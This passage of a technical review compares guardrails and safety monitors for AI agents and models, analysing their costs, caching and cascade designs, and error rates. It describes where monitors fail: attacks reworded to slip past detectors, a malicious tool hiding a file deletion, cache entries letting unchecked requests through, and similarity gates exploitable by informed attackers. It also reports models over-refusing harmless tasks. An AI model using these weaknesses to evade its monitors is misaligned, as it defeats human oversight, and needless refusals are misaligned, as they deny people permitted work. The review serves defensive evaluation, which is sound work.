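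The current text of *ShieldAgent*, from November 2025, contains no ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the loss. The results therefore don't show how much of the saving comes from rule retrieval, the workflow memory or moving questions to the local models. The accuracy gain is also hard to attribute, because ShieldAgent has two models fine-tuned for the job and weights learned from labelled actions, whereas the baselines rely on GPT-4o without such training. Testing Rule Traverse with learned weights, or with the same small models, would have helped. The paper is good evidence that the whole system works better than its rivals on this benchmark, but weak evidence that rule retrieval is the reason.

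### Results on other benchmarks and alongside a working agent

Chen and colleagues also tested ShieldAgent on three existing benchmarks, to which they added policies and both safe and unsafe trajectories. On the 234 web tasks in ST-WebAgentBench, ShieldAgent's accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 84.0% for GuardAgent and 74.1% for Direct. On AgentHarm, which has 110 malicious tasks of many kinds, ShieldAgent scored 86.9%, GuardAgent 78.4% and Direct 76.9%. On VWA-Adv, which tests web agents against attacks through altered instructions and images, ShieldAgent scored 94.1% and Direct 90.3%, slightly ahead of GuardAgent. For an operator with similar traffic, ShieldAgent would add less than four points of accuracy over Direct, and its checks would be much slower.

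ShieldAgent had the lowest FPR on two of the three benchmarks. On ST-WebAgentBench, Direct had 4.2% and ShieldAgent 4.4%, but if each task supplied one safe trajectory, the difference is less than one trajectory. The average accuracy gain across the three benchmarks is given as 7.4% in the paper and 9.4% on Chen and colleagues' project page. Neither figure quite matches the tables, which give an average gain of 6.5 percentage points over the better baseline on each benchmark, or 7.8% in relative terms.

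According to the caption of the detailed AgentHarm table, the numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1 up or down in an alternating pattern, and the overall figure is an average of the altered values. The caption gives no reason, and it is hard to think of a good one. Readers should be able to assume that a results table reports the actual results. A change of 0.1 cannot account for the 8.5-point lead in accuracy, but it matters more for the FPR, where ShieldAgent's 3.9% and GuardAgent's 4.1% are only 0.2 points apart.

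In the most practical test, Chen and colleagues ran each guardrail alongside the AWM agent. The guardrail checked every action and gave feedback so that the agent could correct itself. They measured the compliance rate, the share of successfully completed tasks in which the agent broke no policy.

| Guardrail | Shopping | CMS | Reddit | GitLab | Maps | SuiteCRM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
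| None | 46.8% | 53.2% | 45.9% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 36.0% | 45.4% |
| Direct | 50.2% | 56.1% | 48.3% | 26.5% | 70.2% | 38.5% | 48.3% |
| Rule Traverse | 58.7% | 62.9% | 55.4% | 32.0% | 75.1% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| GuardAgent | 57.9% | 61.5% | 54.8% | 36.1% | 74.3% | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| ShieldAgent | 65.3% | 68.4% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 80.5% | 55.9% | 63.5% |

ShieldAgent has the highest rate in all six environments. It leads the next best guardrail by about five to seven points in four of them and by almost 15 points in GitLab and SuiteCRM. This is stronger evidence for ShieldAgent than its offline accuracy, because it shows that the list of violated rules and the explanation help an agent behave differently. Direct, which seldom identifies the violated rule, barely improves on having no guardrail.

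However, the compliance rate ignores tasks that the agent failed to complete, so a guardrail could raise it simply by making non-compliant tasks fail. The table does not show how many tasks each version of the agent finished. It also omits the average time, which the caption lists. Operators would want that figure most, because the guardrail delays every action.

The compliance rates are also lower than expected from the offline results. Without a guardrail, the agent broke a policy in 55% of its successful tasks. If ShieldAgent had stopped 87% of those tasks and let the rest through, compliance would have risen to about 86%, but it reached only 63.5%. Perhaps the agent often ignored the feedback or failed to find a permitted way to do the task. The agent's violations in ordinary use may also be harder to recognize than those provoked by an attacker, in which case the recall on ShieldAgent-Bench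 overstates what the guardrail would catch in ordinary use.

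## Reusing earlier checks: GuardAgent, SafeHarbor and verdict caches

An agent may make nearly the same request many times in a day, and a guardrail that has already judged it shouldn't need to judge it from scratch. ShieldAgent's workflow memory draws on earlier checks, but the guardrail still makes new model calls each time. How much work a guardrail can save depends on what it stores. It can store worked examples of earlier checks to guide the model. It can store rules, or a boundary between safe and unsafe requests, learned from past cases. Or it can store verdicts in a cache and return them when the same request comes up again.

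Worked examples cannot remove a model call. They make the prompt longer, so each call costs a little more, though they may improve the verdict or prevent a failed first attempt. A learned boundary removes the call when it places a request clearly on the safe side, and a cached verdict removes it whenever the request matches a stored one. In both cases, no model checks the request, so a mistake in the boundary or the cached verdict is not caught.

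### What a hit saves, and what a wrong hit costs

The hit rate, h, is the share of checks that the store answers without a model call. The guardrail has to search the store every time, whether or not it finds anything, so

expected cost per check = lookup + (1 − h) × model call

If a lookup takes 0.05 seconds, a model call takes 3 seconds and the hit rate is 60%, the average check takes 0.05 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.25 seconds instead of 3. The store reduces the average time once the hit rate passes 1.7% (0.05 / 3). Six checks in ten finish in 0.05 seconds and the other four take 3.05, so the median latency is 0.05 seconds, but the P90 latency is 3.05 seconds, slightly worse than with no store.

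Now suppose that 0.5% of hits return an outdated verdict, one that a fresh check would no longer give, so that 0.6 × 0.5% = 0.3% of all checks are affected. If 1% of checked items are unsafe, and every outdated verdict lets through an unsafe item that a fresh check would have caught, the guardrail's recall falls by 30 percentage points. If every outdated verdict wrongly blocks a safe item instead, the FPR rises by only about 0.3 points. To judge a cache, the operator therefore needs to know what share of the unsafe items it lets through, because the error rate for cache hits doesn't distinguish between these cases.

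### GuardAgent: worked examples for each new check

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents the guard agent used as a baseline in the ShieldAgent tests. The operator supplies rules in plain language and a description of the agent to protect. For each check, a language model reads these and the agent's input and output, then writes a step-by-step plan. A second call turns the plan into a short program, using a list of ready-made functions, and GuardAgent runs the program to get the verdict. For example, if an administrator asks a hospital agent for a patient's laboratory results, the program compares the databases the agent needs with those open to administrators, and denies access.

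GuardAgent's memory holds the protected agent's inputs and outputs from earlier cases, along with the plan and code GuardAgent used for each. GuardAgent retrieves the cases with the smallest Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) to the current one and adds them to the prompts for both the plan and the code. It still makes at least two model calls, whatever it retrieves.

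Xiang and colleagues built two test sets. EICU-AC has 316 requests to a hospital agent from physicians, nurses and administrators, and Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks with six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence. GuardAgent, using GPT-4, was 98.7% accurate on EICU-AC and 90.0% accurate on Mind2Web-SC. A single GPT-4 prompt with the same number of examples but no code reached 97.5% and 82.5%. The difference probably comes mostly from the code, since both methods had examples.

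To test whether the choice of examples matters, Xiang and colleagues had GuardAgent retrieve the least similar cases instead of the most similar. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.1% on the hospital requests and from 90.0% to 84.0% on the web tasks, and they conclude that relevant examples help. The hospital difference is two requests out of 316, which could easily be chance. The web accuracy of 84.0% is inconsistent with the precision of 100% and recall of 79% in the same table. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe tasks, those figures mean no false alarms and 79 violations caught, which is an accuracy of 89.5%. If the precision and recall are right, GuardAgent missed one more violation with the least similar examples, and its accuracy fell by half a point rather than six.

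A second experiment shows a larger effect. Without the ready-made functions and the code examples, GuardAgent's accuracy on the hospital requests was 90.8%, and 29 of its 316 programs failed to run at first. With both, every program ran. After a failure, the model reads the error message and tries again, which took 15.2 seconds on average. Avoiding 29 failures therefore saves an average of at least 1.4 seconds per check. Examples can make up for the time they add by preventing second attempts, but the experiment removed the functions and the examples together, so it doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

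The examples clearly make the prompts longer. On the hospital requests, one example takes up 298 of the prompt's 571 words, and on the web tasks one takes up 494 of 1,265. GuardAgent used three examples for the web tasks, so its prompts there must have been well over 2,000 words long. The retrieval experiment is too weak to show that the examples improve accuracy. If they do, the longer prompts are reasonable, since the added words are all input tokens.

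### SafeHarbor: rules paired with exceptions

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) stores rules drawn from past cases instead of the cases themselves. It starts from AgentAlign, a dataset of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless agent tasks. A language model (Qwen2.5-72B) rewrites the harmful tasks to make them harder to recognize, for instance by presenting them as an urgent order from a security officer or as training-course material. For each harmful case, the software finds the three most similar harmless ones, and the model writes a prohibition and an exemption from these cases. A pair on harassment, for example, forbids impersonating people to cause distress but permits looking up public profiles.

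The software arranges these pairs in a tree, which groups related cases into clusters and stores the pairs in each cluster's leaves. A new case starts a cluster if it resembles none of the existing ones. Otherwise it gets its own leaf or refines the rules in the nearest leaf, depending on how much it raises the cluster's entropy. To calculate entropy, the software turns each member's similarity to the cluster's centre into a share of the total. Liu and colleagues treat a large rise in entropy as a sign of a new kind of attack. The published formula seems to work against that aim, because an unusual case lies far from the centre, gets a small share and so tends to raise the entropy less than a typical case would.

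When a request arrives, SafeHarbor compares its embedding with the centre of each cluster, picks the closest clusters, and takes the best-matching leaf from each. The model that runs the protected agent then judges the request with the rules from those leaves in its prompt. Retrieval takes about 40 milliseconds.

The rules greatly change the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues tested five judges with and without the rules and reported the attack success rate. The recall below is one minus that rate.

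| Judge | FPR without rules | FPR with rules | Recall without rules | Recall with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 12.0% | 98.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7% | 13.0% | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8% | 17.7% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-8B | 55.8% | 17.3% | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| Llama Guard | 13.5% | 8.6% | 88.0% | 84.1% |

Liu and colleagues stress the fall in false refusals, which is large for every general-purpose judge. But the rules also lower each judge's recall by between four and eight points. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 1.0% to 7.7%. The rules are still worthwhile where attacks are rare, because at a prevalence of 1% they would raise the same judge's precision from about 2% to 7%. An operator who fears one missed attack more than hundreds of false alarms might prefer the judge without the rules.

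The exemptions seem to be the main reason the system refuses few harmless tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the complete system, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 9.1% to 25.0% and refusals of harmful ones from 89.2% to 94.3%.

### How many calls SafeHarbor's gate removes

SafeHarbor can skip the judge. A small neural network scores how close the request is to a typical harmful one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software also measures the cosine similarity between the request and its closest match in a database of harmless tasks. If the harm score is below 0.2 and the similarity is above 0.65, the request goes through without a model call.

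With the cautious thresholds that Liu and colleagues recommend, fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests skip the judge, but only 23% to 25% of harmless ones do, so about three in four harmless requests still need it. These measurements, reported in the appendix, contradict the main text's claim that the gate handles most of the traffic. Looser thresholds let through up to 6.25% of harmful requests, and stricter ones cut the share of harmless requests that skip the judge to about 10%. If 1% of requests are harmful, the recommended gate would let through at most about one harmful request for every 4,800 harmless ones, which is a good safety record.

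The paper also attributes SafeHarbor's low latency to the gate. SafeHarbor takes 307 milliseconds on average, compared with 379 for Llama Guard and 6,433 for GuardAgent. With a lookup of 40 milliseconds and a hit rate of 24%, the cost formula gives about 350 milliseconds for the judge's call. Without the gate, the average would be about 390 milliseconds, so the gate saves perhaps 80 milliseconds per request. That is too little to explain why SafeHarbor is about twenty times faster than GuardAgent. The more likely reason is that SafeHarbor makes one short call, while GuardAgent writes a plan and a program. SafeHarbor also uses the agent's own model as the judge, so it needs 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 30 for an agent with a separate Llama Guard.

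The results for the complete system are more mixed than the claim of state-of-the-art performance suggests. The tests used AgentHarm, which includes malicious tasks and harmless counterparts. With SafeHarbor, GPT-4o refused 93.2% of harmful tasks and 25.0% of harmless ones. With A-Mem, a general memory system for agents that wasn't designed as a guardrail, it refused 86.9% and 9.1%. If 1% of tasks were harmful, about 9% of the refusals with A-Mem would be justified, but fewer than 4% with SafeHarbor. These figures include the agent's own refusals, and GPT-4o refused half of the harmless tasks even without a guardrail. SafeHarbor helped GPT-5, the newest agent tested, less. It raised refusals of harmful tasks from 69.3% to 84.9%, and of harmless ones from 2.8% to 5.6%.

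A larger memory isn't always better. In a test without the small network and the rewritten attacks, Liu and colleagues gradually added harmful examples to the memory. Refusals of harmless tasks fell from 19.3% with 250 examples to 8.0% with 1,000, then rose to 14.2% with 1,500 and stayed there with 2,000. Refusals of harmful tasks barely changed, from 88.6% with 1,000 examples to 89.2% with 2,000. An operator who lets such a memory grow should keep measuring the FPR, since extra examples may raise it while stopping hardly any more harmful tasks.

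### AgentTrust: checking only the new part of a session

Verdict caches promise the largest saving per hit, but an agent's session makes exact repeats rare. The session grows with every step, and a guardrail that reads all of it never sees quite the same text twice. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a guardrail with a partial solution. AgentTrust checks each tool call against 170 fixed rules and can send ambiguous cases to a language model, the judge. Before it does so, it chooses one of three routes:

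- If the context and the action are identical to an earlier request, it returns the stored verdict, with no model call.
- If less than 20% of the context has changed and all the changes are at the end, it sends the judge only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict.
- In all other cases, it sends the judge the full context.

To detect changes, AgentTrust splits the context into blocks and computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does.

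Yang tested this on 100 simulated sessions of 50 turns each. Each session began with about 6,250 tokens and grew by 500 to 3,000 characters per turn. Each turn also had a 10% chance of an edit in the middle of the earlier text. Of the 5,000 checks, none was an exact cache hit, 88.6% needed only the new text and 11.4% needed the full context. In the median session, the judge would have received about 96,000 tokens instead of 750,000, and the average reduction was 87.1%.

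This saves input tokens but not model calls. All 5,000 checks would still have called the judge, so the hit rate in the cost formula is zero. Yang explains that the simulation made every turn unique, and expects some exact hits in real traffic, where users repeat prompts. The time saved would be less than 87%, because the judge still has to write its verdict each time. API providers' discounts for repeated prompts offer some of the saving in money without AgentTrust.

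The test called no model and estimated tokens from the number of characters, so it did not measure whether the partial checks are accurate. They are probably not always accurate, because the prompt for a partial check tells the judge not to analyse the earlier context again. If an agent reads a strange instruction on a web page in turn 5 and acts on it in turn 30, the judge may see the action without the instruction that explains it. A wrong verdict can also persist, because its summary goes into the next check. AgentTrust also has a component that looks for seven known sequences of suspicious steps, which might catch some of these cases, but Yang found no measurable benefit from it on single-action benchmarks.

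AgentTrust handles timeouts well. If the judge doesn't answer in time, the verdict is "review", which holds the action for a person or a second policy to decide. A guardrail that let actions through after a timeout would lose recall whenever its memory or model was slow.

### AgentBouncer: thousands of decisions, eight model calls

Exact repeats become common if a guardrail judges smaller units. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) guards coding agents at the level of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. This reveals actions that the agent's tool calls hide. In one of the paper's attacks, a tool presented as a patch checker also deletes a system file. The agent's conversation shows only a successful check, but the deletion needs a system call, so AgentBouncer can block it before it takes effect.

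AgentBouncer has to make many decisions because even a simple command opens many files. An average coding task led to 28,167 decisions. For each request, AgentBouncer first looks for an identical one that the model has already judged in the same run. It then tries a list of 60 fixed rules, which allow things like running standard system programs. Next it looks for a "promoted" decision, in which the model approved the whole folder around a file rather than the file alone. If none of these checks settles the request, AgentBouncer calls the model (GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests), which judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it.

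| Decided by | Decisions per task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | about 27,235 | 96.69% |
| Exact and promoted decisions | about 924 | 3.28% |
| Language model | 7.8 | 0.03% |

The fixed rules settle most decisions but leave about 932 requests per task, and the caches answer all but eight of those. At the measured 3.3 seconds per model call, the cache hits save around 50 minutes per task if the calls run one after another. The caches settle only 3.28% of all decisions, but about 99% of those that would otherwise reach the model. A reported hit rate therefore means little unless the developers also say which requests they counted.

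AgentBouncer still adds considerable delay. A task without any attack took 108 seconds with it and 60 seconds without it, and its model calls added $0.0036 to the cost. Those calls account for only about 25 of the extra seconds. If the other 23 or so come from intercepting system calls and looking up decisions, each of the 28,167 decisions takes a little under a millisecond.

Joos and Pradel also measured the errors, which few developers of caches do. They tested 340 cases, combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering the attack. Without a guardrail, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. With AgentBouncer, 36 attacks (10.59%) did, two of them because of the cache. In one, the model had allowed a harmless command to read a file about the processor and had extended that decision to all of `/sys`, a folder of system information. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting from the same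 folder, and AgentBouncer allowed it without calling the model. The mistake did little damage, and a fresh check might not have stopped it either, because the model allowed the same read in other versions of the attack.

On harmless tasks, AgentBouncer wrongly blocked something in 3.42% of tool calls, but only 0.25% of tool calls failed as a result. The agent solved 72.94% of the tasks, about as many as without a guardrail (71.47%). It needs the few remaining model calls to solve this many. When Joos and Pradel replaced the model with a rule that denied everything not on the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of the tasks.

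A cache can repeat wrong denials as well as wrong approvals. In the attack tests, 79% of AgentBouncer's false alarms were refusals to open `/etc/passwd`, a file that ordinary commands read to display user names. Once the model has refused such a request, the exact cache repeats the refusal for the rest of the run. These refusals were harmless because most commands show a user number when they can't look up the name. If the task needed the refused file, a single mistake by the model could block the agent repeatedly.

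### Changed context, changed policy and near-duplicates

AgentBouncer discards its cached decisions at the end of each run because the right decision depends on the task, although keeping them would save more calls. An agent adding a folder to the system's search path needs to write to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever a terminal opens. An agent updating a README file has no reason to write there, and a malicious line in `~/.bashrc` would run each time. Both agents would make the same request, so a cache that stored only the request would give one of them the wrong answer.

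Context can change within a run too. Joos and Pradel give the example of an attacker who overwrites a script after the model has approved running it, so the cache allows the altered script to run. AgentBouncer has some protection against this, because the script must make further system calls to do any harm, and those are new requests. A guardrail that checks only the command to run the script lacks this protection, but it could include a hash of the script's contents in the stored request so that an altered script no longer matches.

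A policy change should also clear the cache, or at least the affected part. AgentTrust's published algorithm identifies a stored verdict by the context and the action alone, so if the operator rewrites the judge's instructions or switches to another model, old verdicts can remain in use until they expire. Adding a version number for the instructions and the model to the stored request would prevent this with very little overhead. New fixed rules take effect at once because AgentTrust applies them on every check and uses the stricter verdict. SafeHarbor's learned rules are harder to update. They come from a dataset of examples, not from policy clauses, so an operator who changes one clause cannot simply look up which stored rules to replace.

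An operator can also raise the hit rate by reusing verdicts for similar requests, but this is risky for agent actions because a small change in the text can reverse the right verdict. Yang built such pairs into a benchmark. The command `rm -rf ./node_modules` deletes a project's downloaded packages, which the agent can easily download again, while `rm -rf /` tries to delete everything on the machine. Similarity is good enough for choosing GuardAgent's examples because a model still examines the new case before giving a verdict.

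SafeHarbor's gate relies on similarity, and its low leak rate of 0.5% shows that this can work for ordinary requests if the thresholds are strict. But attackers can choose their words. When Liu and colleagues rewrote harmful tasks to look innocent, the share that Llama Guard detected fell from 90.4% to 29.8%. They do not report how many requests written to resemble the stored harmless ones would pass the gate. Until someone measures that, the 0.5% is best read as the leak rate for attackers who don't know the gate exists.

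## A cheap probe before a large classifier: Constitutional Classifiers++

SafeHarbor's gate and the verdict caches skip the large model when a request resembles an earlier one. A cascade can also skip it for unfamiliar requests, because a small classifier scores every item and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a cascade for Claude models whose first stage takes almost no compute. A few numbers about the two stages determine how much compute such a system saves and how much it misses.

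### The arithmetic of two stages

Write c₁ for the cost of running the first stage on one item, c₂ for the cost of the second stage, and e for the escalation rate, the share of items that the first stage sends to the second. The cost has the same form as with a cache, with e in place of 1 − h:

cost per item = c₁ + e × c₂

Even if the first stage took no compute, a cascade would need a fraction e of the compute used to run the second stage on everything, where e is the escalation rate. This rate depends on the first stage's errors. If the first stage escalates a share r₁ of the unsafe items and f₁ of the safe ones, then e = πr₁ + (1 − π)f₁, where π is the prevalence of unsafe items. When unsafe items are rare, e is close to f₁, so most second-stage calls are on safe items.

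Suppose the cascade blocks an item only if both stages flag it. Write r₂ for the share of the escalated unsafe items that the second stage catches, and f₂ for the share of the escalated safe items that it wrongly flags. Then

recall = r₁ × r₂

FPR = f₁ × f₂

The system's recall can't exceed the first stage's, because the second stage never checks an unsafe item that the first stage lets through. A false alarm in the first stage does much less damage because it only leads to another check, so developers set the first threshold low.

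Both r₂ and f₂ apply to escalated items, which are not typical traffic. A safe item that looks suspicious to one classifier will often look suspicious to another, so f₂ is usually higher than the second stage's FPR on all traffic. Multiplying the two stages' FPRs, each measured on all traffic, would therefore usually understate the cascade's FPR.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 items are unsafe. The first stage uses a hundredth as much compute per item as the second and escalates 95% of the unsafe items and 5% of the safe ones, or 950 + 4,950 = 5,900 items. The second stage catches 90% of the unsafe items it receives and flags 4% of the safe ones. Suppose also that if the second stage judged all 100,000 items, it would catch 885 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 990 safe ones.

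| | Second stage on everything | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items caught | 885 | 855 |
| Safe items flagged | 990 | 198 |
| Recall | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| FPR | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 47.2% | 81.2% |
| Cost, in second-stage checks | 100,000 | 6,900 |

The cascade uses about a fourteenth as much compute and raises a fifth as many false alarms, but it misses 30 more unsafe items. To catch them, an operator has to lower the first threshold. If escalating 99% of the unsafe items also meant escalating 20% of the safe ones, the cascade's compute use would more than triple.

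The same formulas hold if one model does both jobs, but c₁ is then no longer negligible. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the same model gives a fast verdict first and then reasons.

### From two separate checks to one exchange classifier

In 2025 Anthropic presented the first Constitutional Classifiers, guard models meant mainly to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. One classifier read the user's input and another read Claude's output. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage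 points.

When separate classifiers check the prompt and the reply, a harmful reply can look innocent to the one that hasn't seen the prompt, because the prompt may have given ordinary words a second meaning. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This more than halved the rate of successful attacks in human testing, but it needed 50% more compute than the two classifiers.

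The next version split the exchange classifier into two stages. A small classifier screened all traffic, and a larger one judged what the small one escalated. This used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The final version, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaced the small classifier with a probe and used over 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

| System | Compute, first generation = 100 | Flag rate on production traffic |
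|---|---|---|
| First generation (Anthropic's re-implementation) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost formula shows that escalation alone can't account for these reductions in compute. In the two-stage version, the screening model was about a third the size of the second-stage model. If compute is proportional to size, screening could reduce compute by at most a factor of about three compared with running the second stage on everything. The rest of the 5.4-fold reduction must come from other changes, and Anthropic's researchers mention updated classifiers and more efficient inference.

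The probe version escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which by itself can reduce compute by at most a factor of 18. A factor of 43 also requires a second stage that uses less than half the compute of the original exchange classifier. Running that second stage on all traffic would use about 64 on the table's scale (3.5 / 0.055). A screening model a third as large would use about 21, or three quarters of the two-stage version's total. If both versions used the same second stage, screening therefore accounted for most of the two-stage version's compute, and the probe removed almost all of that screening compute.

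Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the guardrail would need about the same compute while the replies would need less.

### How the probe reuses the model's own work

When a language model processes or generates text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get one score. It doesn't have to process the text again because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed.

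Anthropic's researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The 4-billion-parameter version, used as a separate guard, would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the guarded model can save computation this way, and a probe trained on one model's activations won't work on another's.

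Training the probe was harder than running it, because the labels covered whole exchanges while the probe had to produce a score at each token, in time to stop a reply. The researchers averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one alarming word couldn't trigger the probe. They also weighted the training penalty towards the tokens with the highest scores. Without this weighting, training would penalise the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turned harmful. The weighting also penalises high scores anywhere in a harmless exchange, which matters because one flag is enough to end the reply.

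In an offline test on about 7,000 past attack exchanges, the researchers set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, which was better than the small screening model and almost as good as a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, so a second stage was still useful.

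For that second stage, the researchers used the Haiku guard model but did not let it decide alone. The final score combines both classifiers:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The scores are logits, so a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at even odds. If the probe gives an escalated exchange an 88% chance of being harmful (a logit of 2) and the classifier gives it 5% (about −3), the final score is −0.25, or about 44%. A very confident score from either model can thus outweigh a moderately confident score from the other. The probe still limits recall, because any exchange it doesn't escalate goes through.

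The probe gets slightly more than half the weight because it complements the Haiku classifier. Their rankings of the attacks were less alike than those of two ordinary guard models, so each could correct some of the other's errors. In the offline test, the pair did better than either alone and better than two guard models together. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

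The same test suggested that a cascade of the two could beat the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of the compute, which would mean escalating only about 1% of exchanges. On real traffic, the probe escalated more than five times that share. The escalation rate depends on both the threshold and the traffic, so developers can't determine it from a benchmark.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% says about errors

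In December 2025, Anthropic measured the final system in a shadow deployment on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real exchanges without acting on the scores. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the combined score flagged about 500, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the figure is a flag rate, which counts flags on all traffic, harmful or not. In the notation used earlier,

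flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

where R is recall and F is the FPR. One measured number can't determine three unknown ones. If 400 of the 500 flagged exchanges were real attempts to get help with weapons, precision was 80%. If five were, it was 1%. Recall depends on the harmful exchanges that went through, and the flag rate contains no information about those. A guardrail that was switched off would have a flag rate of zero.

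The flag rate sets an upper limit on the FPR. Nearly all the traffic is presumably harmless, so the system can't be flagging much more than 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The FPR is the most important number for ordinary users, and here it is very low.

The claim of an 87% drop in refusals is less convincing. The 87% comes from comparing a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first generation's original tests. When Anthropic's researchers re-implemented the first-generation system and measured it on production traffic, it flagged 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate versions flagged less than the final one. These rates may come from different periods, and a change in what users asked could explain some of the differences.

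In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, Anthropic found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single method that works for many harmful questions).

### Google DeepMind's probes, which can also block alone

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, also January 2026) describes a similar cascade. Its probes use only the user's prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. High precision is difficult here because legitimate security work involves many of the same questions.

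The cascade has two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the prompt goes through. If it is above the upper one, the cascade flags the prompt at once. Only scores in between go to a general-purpose language model with a detection prompt. Recall is now a sum:

recall = share of unsafe items above the upper threshold + share in between × the language model's recall on them

The FPR has the same form. The cascade saves language model calls when the probe's score is very low or very high, but unlike Anthropic's second stage, the language model can't correct the probe's confident false alarms.

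With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone while sending Flash about 8% of prompts. Kramár and colleagues also report a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. An escalation rate of 8% should cut the cost only by a factor of 12.5, so the two figures probably describe different thresholds. Prompt length may also explain the difference, because the formula treats c₂ as a constant but some test prompts ran to more than 900,000 tokens. A cascade will cost less than its escalation rate suggests if it escalates mainly short prompts, and more if it escalates mainly long ones.

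The error bars are wide, and most operating points have overlapping intervals. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best point by sweeping the thresholds and comparing test results, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter. Selecting it this way still makes its performance look slightly better than an operator should expect.

"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has an error of 2.64%, close to Flash's 2.04%, but the two differ more in their separate rates of false alarms and missed attacks.

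| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, learned average | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe (20 heads), highest-scoring tokens | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Selected probe, highest-scoring short window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

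All four probes were trained on short prompts, and three fail badly on long ones. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens hides a short attack. Taking the highest-scoring tokens causes false alarms, because in so much text some harmless token will almost always score high. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of these averages, which is close to Anthropic's smoothing over 16. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

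The selected probe still misses almost twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash does. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Putting Flash behind the probe helps only with attacks for which the probe's score is uncertain.

### Escalating where the expert would help

The Gemini cascade escalates when the probe is uncertain. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that uncertainty is a poor guide because it doesn't show whether the larger model (the "expert") would do better. In one of their examples, a probe correctly rates a routine wrist-scan report as low-stakes, but a rule based on uncertainty sends it to the expert, which misclassifies it. In another, the probe passes a harmful question with high confidence, so the same rule doesn't send it to the expert, which would have caught it.

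Their method adds a second probe, which reads the same activations and predicts the value of a call:

value = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

The correct label is unknown during deployment, so Pona and colleagues compute these values on labelled examples and train the second probe to predict them. The cascade calls the expert when the predicted value exceeds a threshold, and the expert's score then replaces the first probe's.

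The operator can guarantee either a limit on expert calls or a safety target. With a call limit, such as 30% of items, the software looks for the best performance within it; with a safety target, it looks for the fewest calls that meet it. It first discards any threshold that requires more calls than another without performing better. It then tests the rest in order on held-out data, using a binomial test of whether the true rate could still break the limit. It stops at the first candidate that fails and picks the best of those that passed. With a 90% confidence setting, the chosen threshold should break the limit in at most one calibration out of ten.

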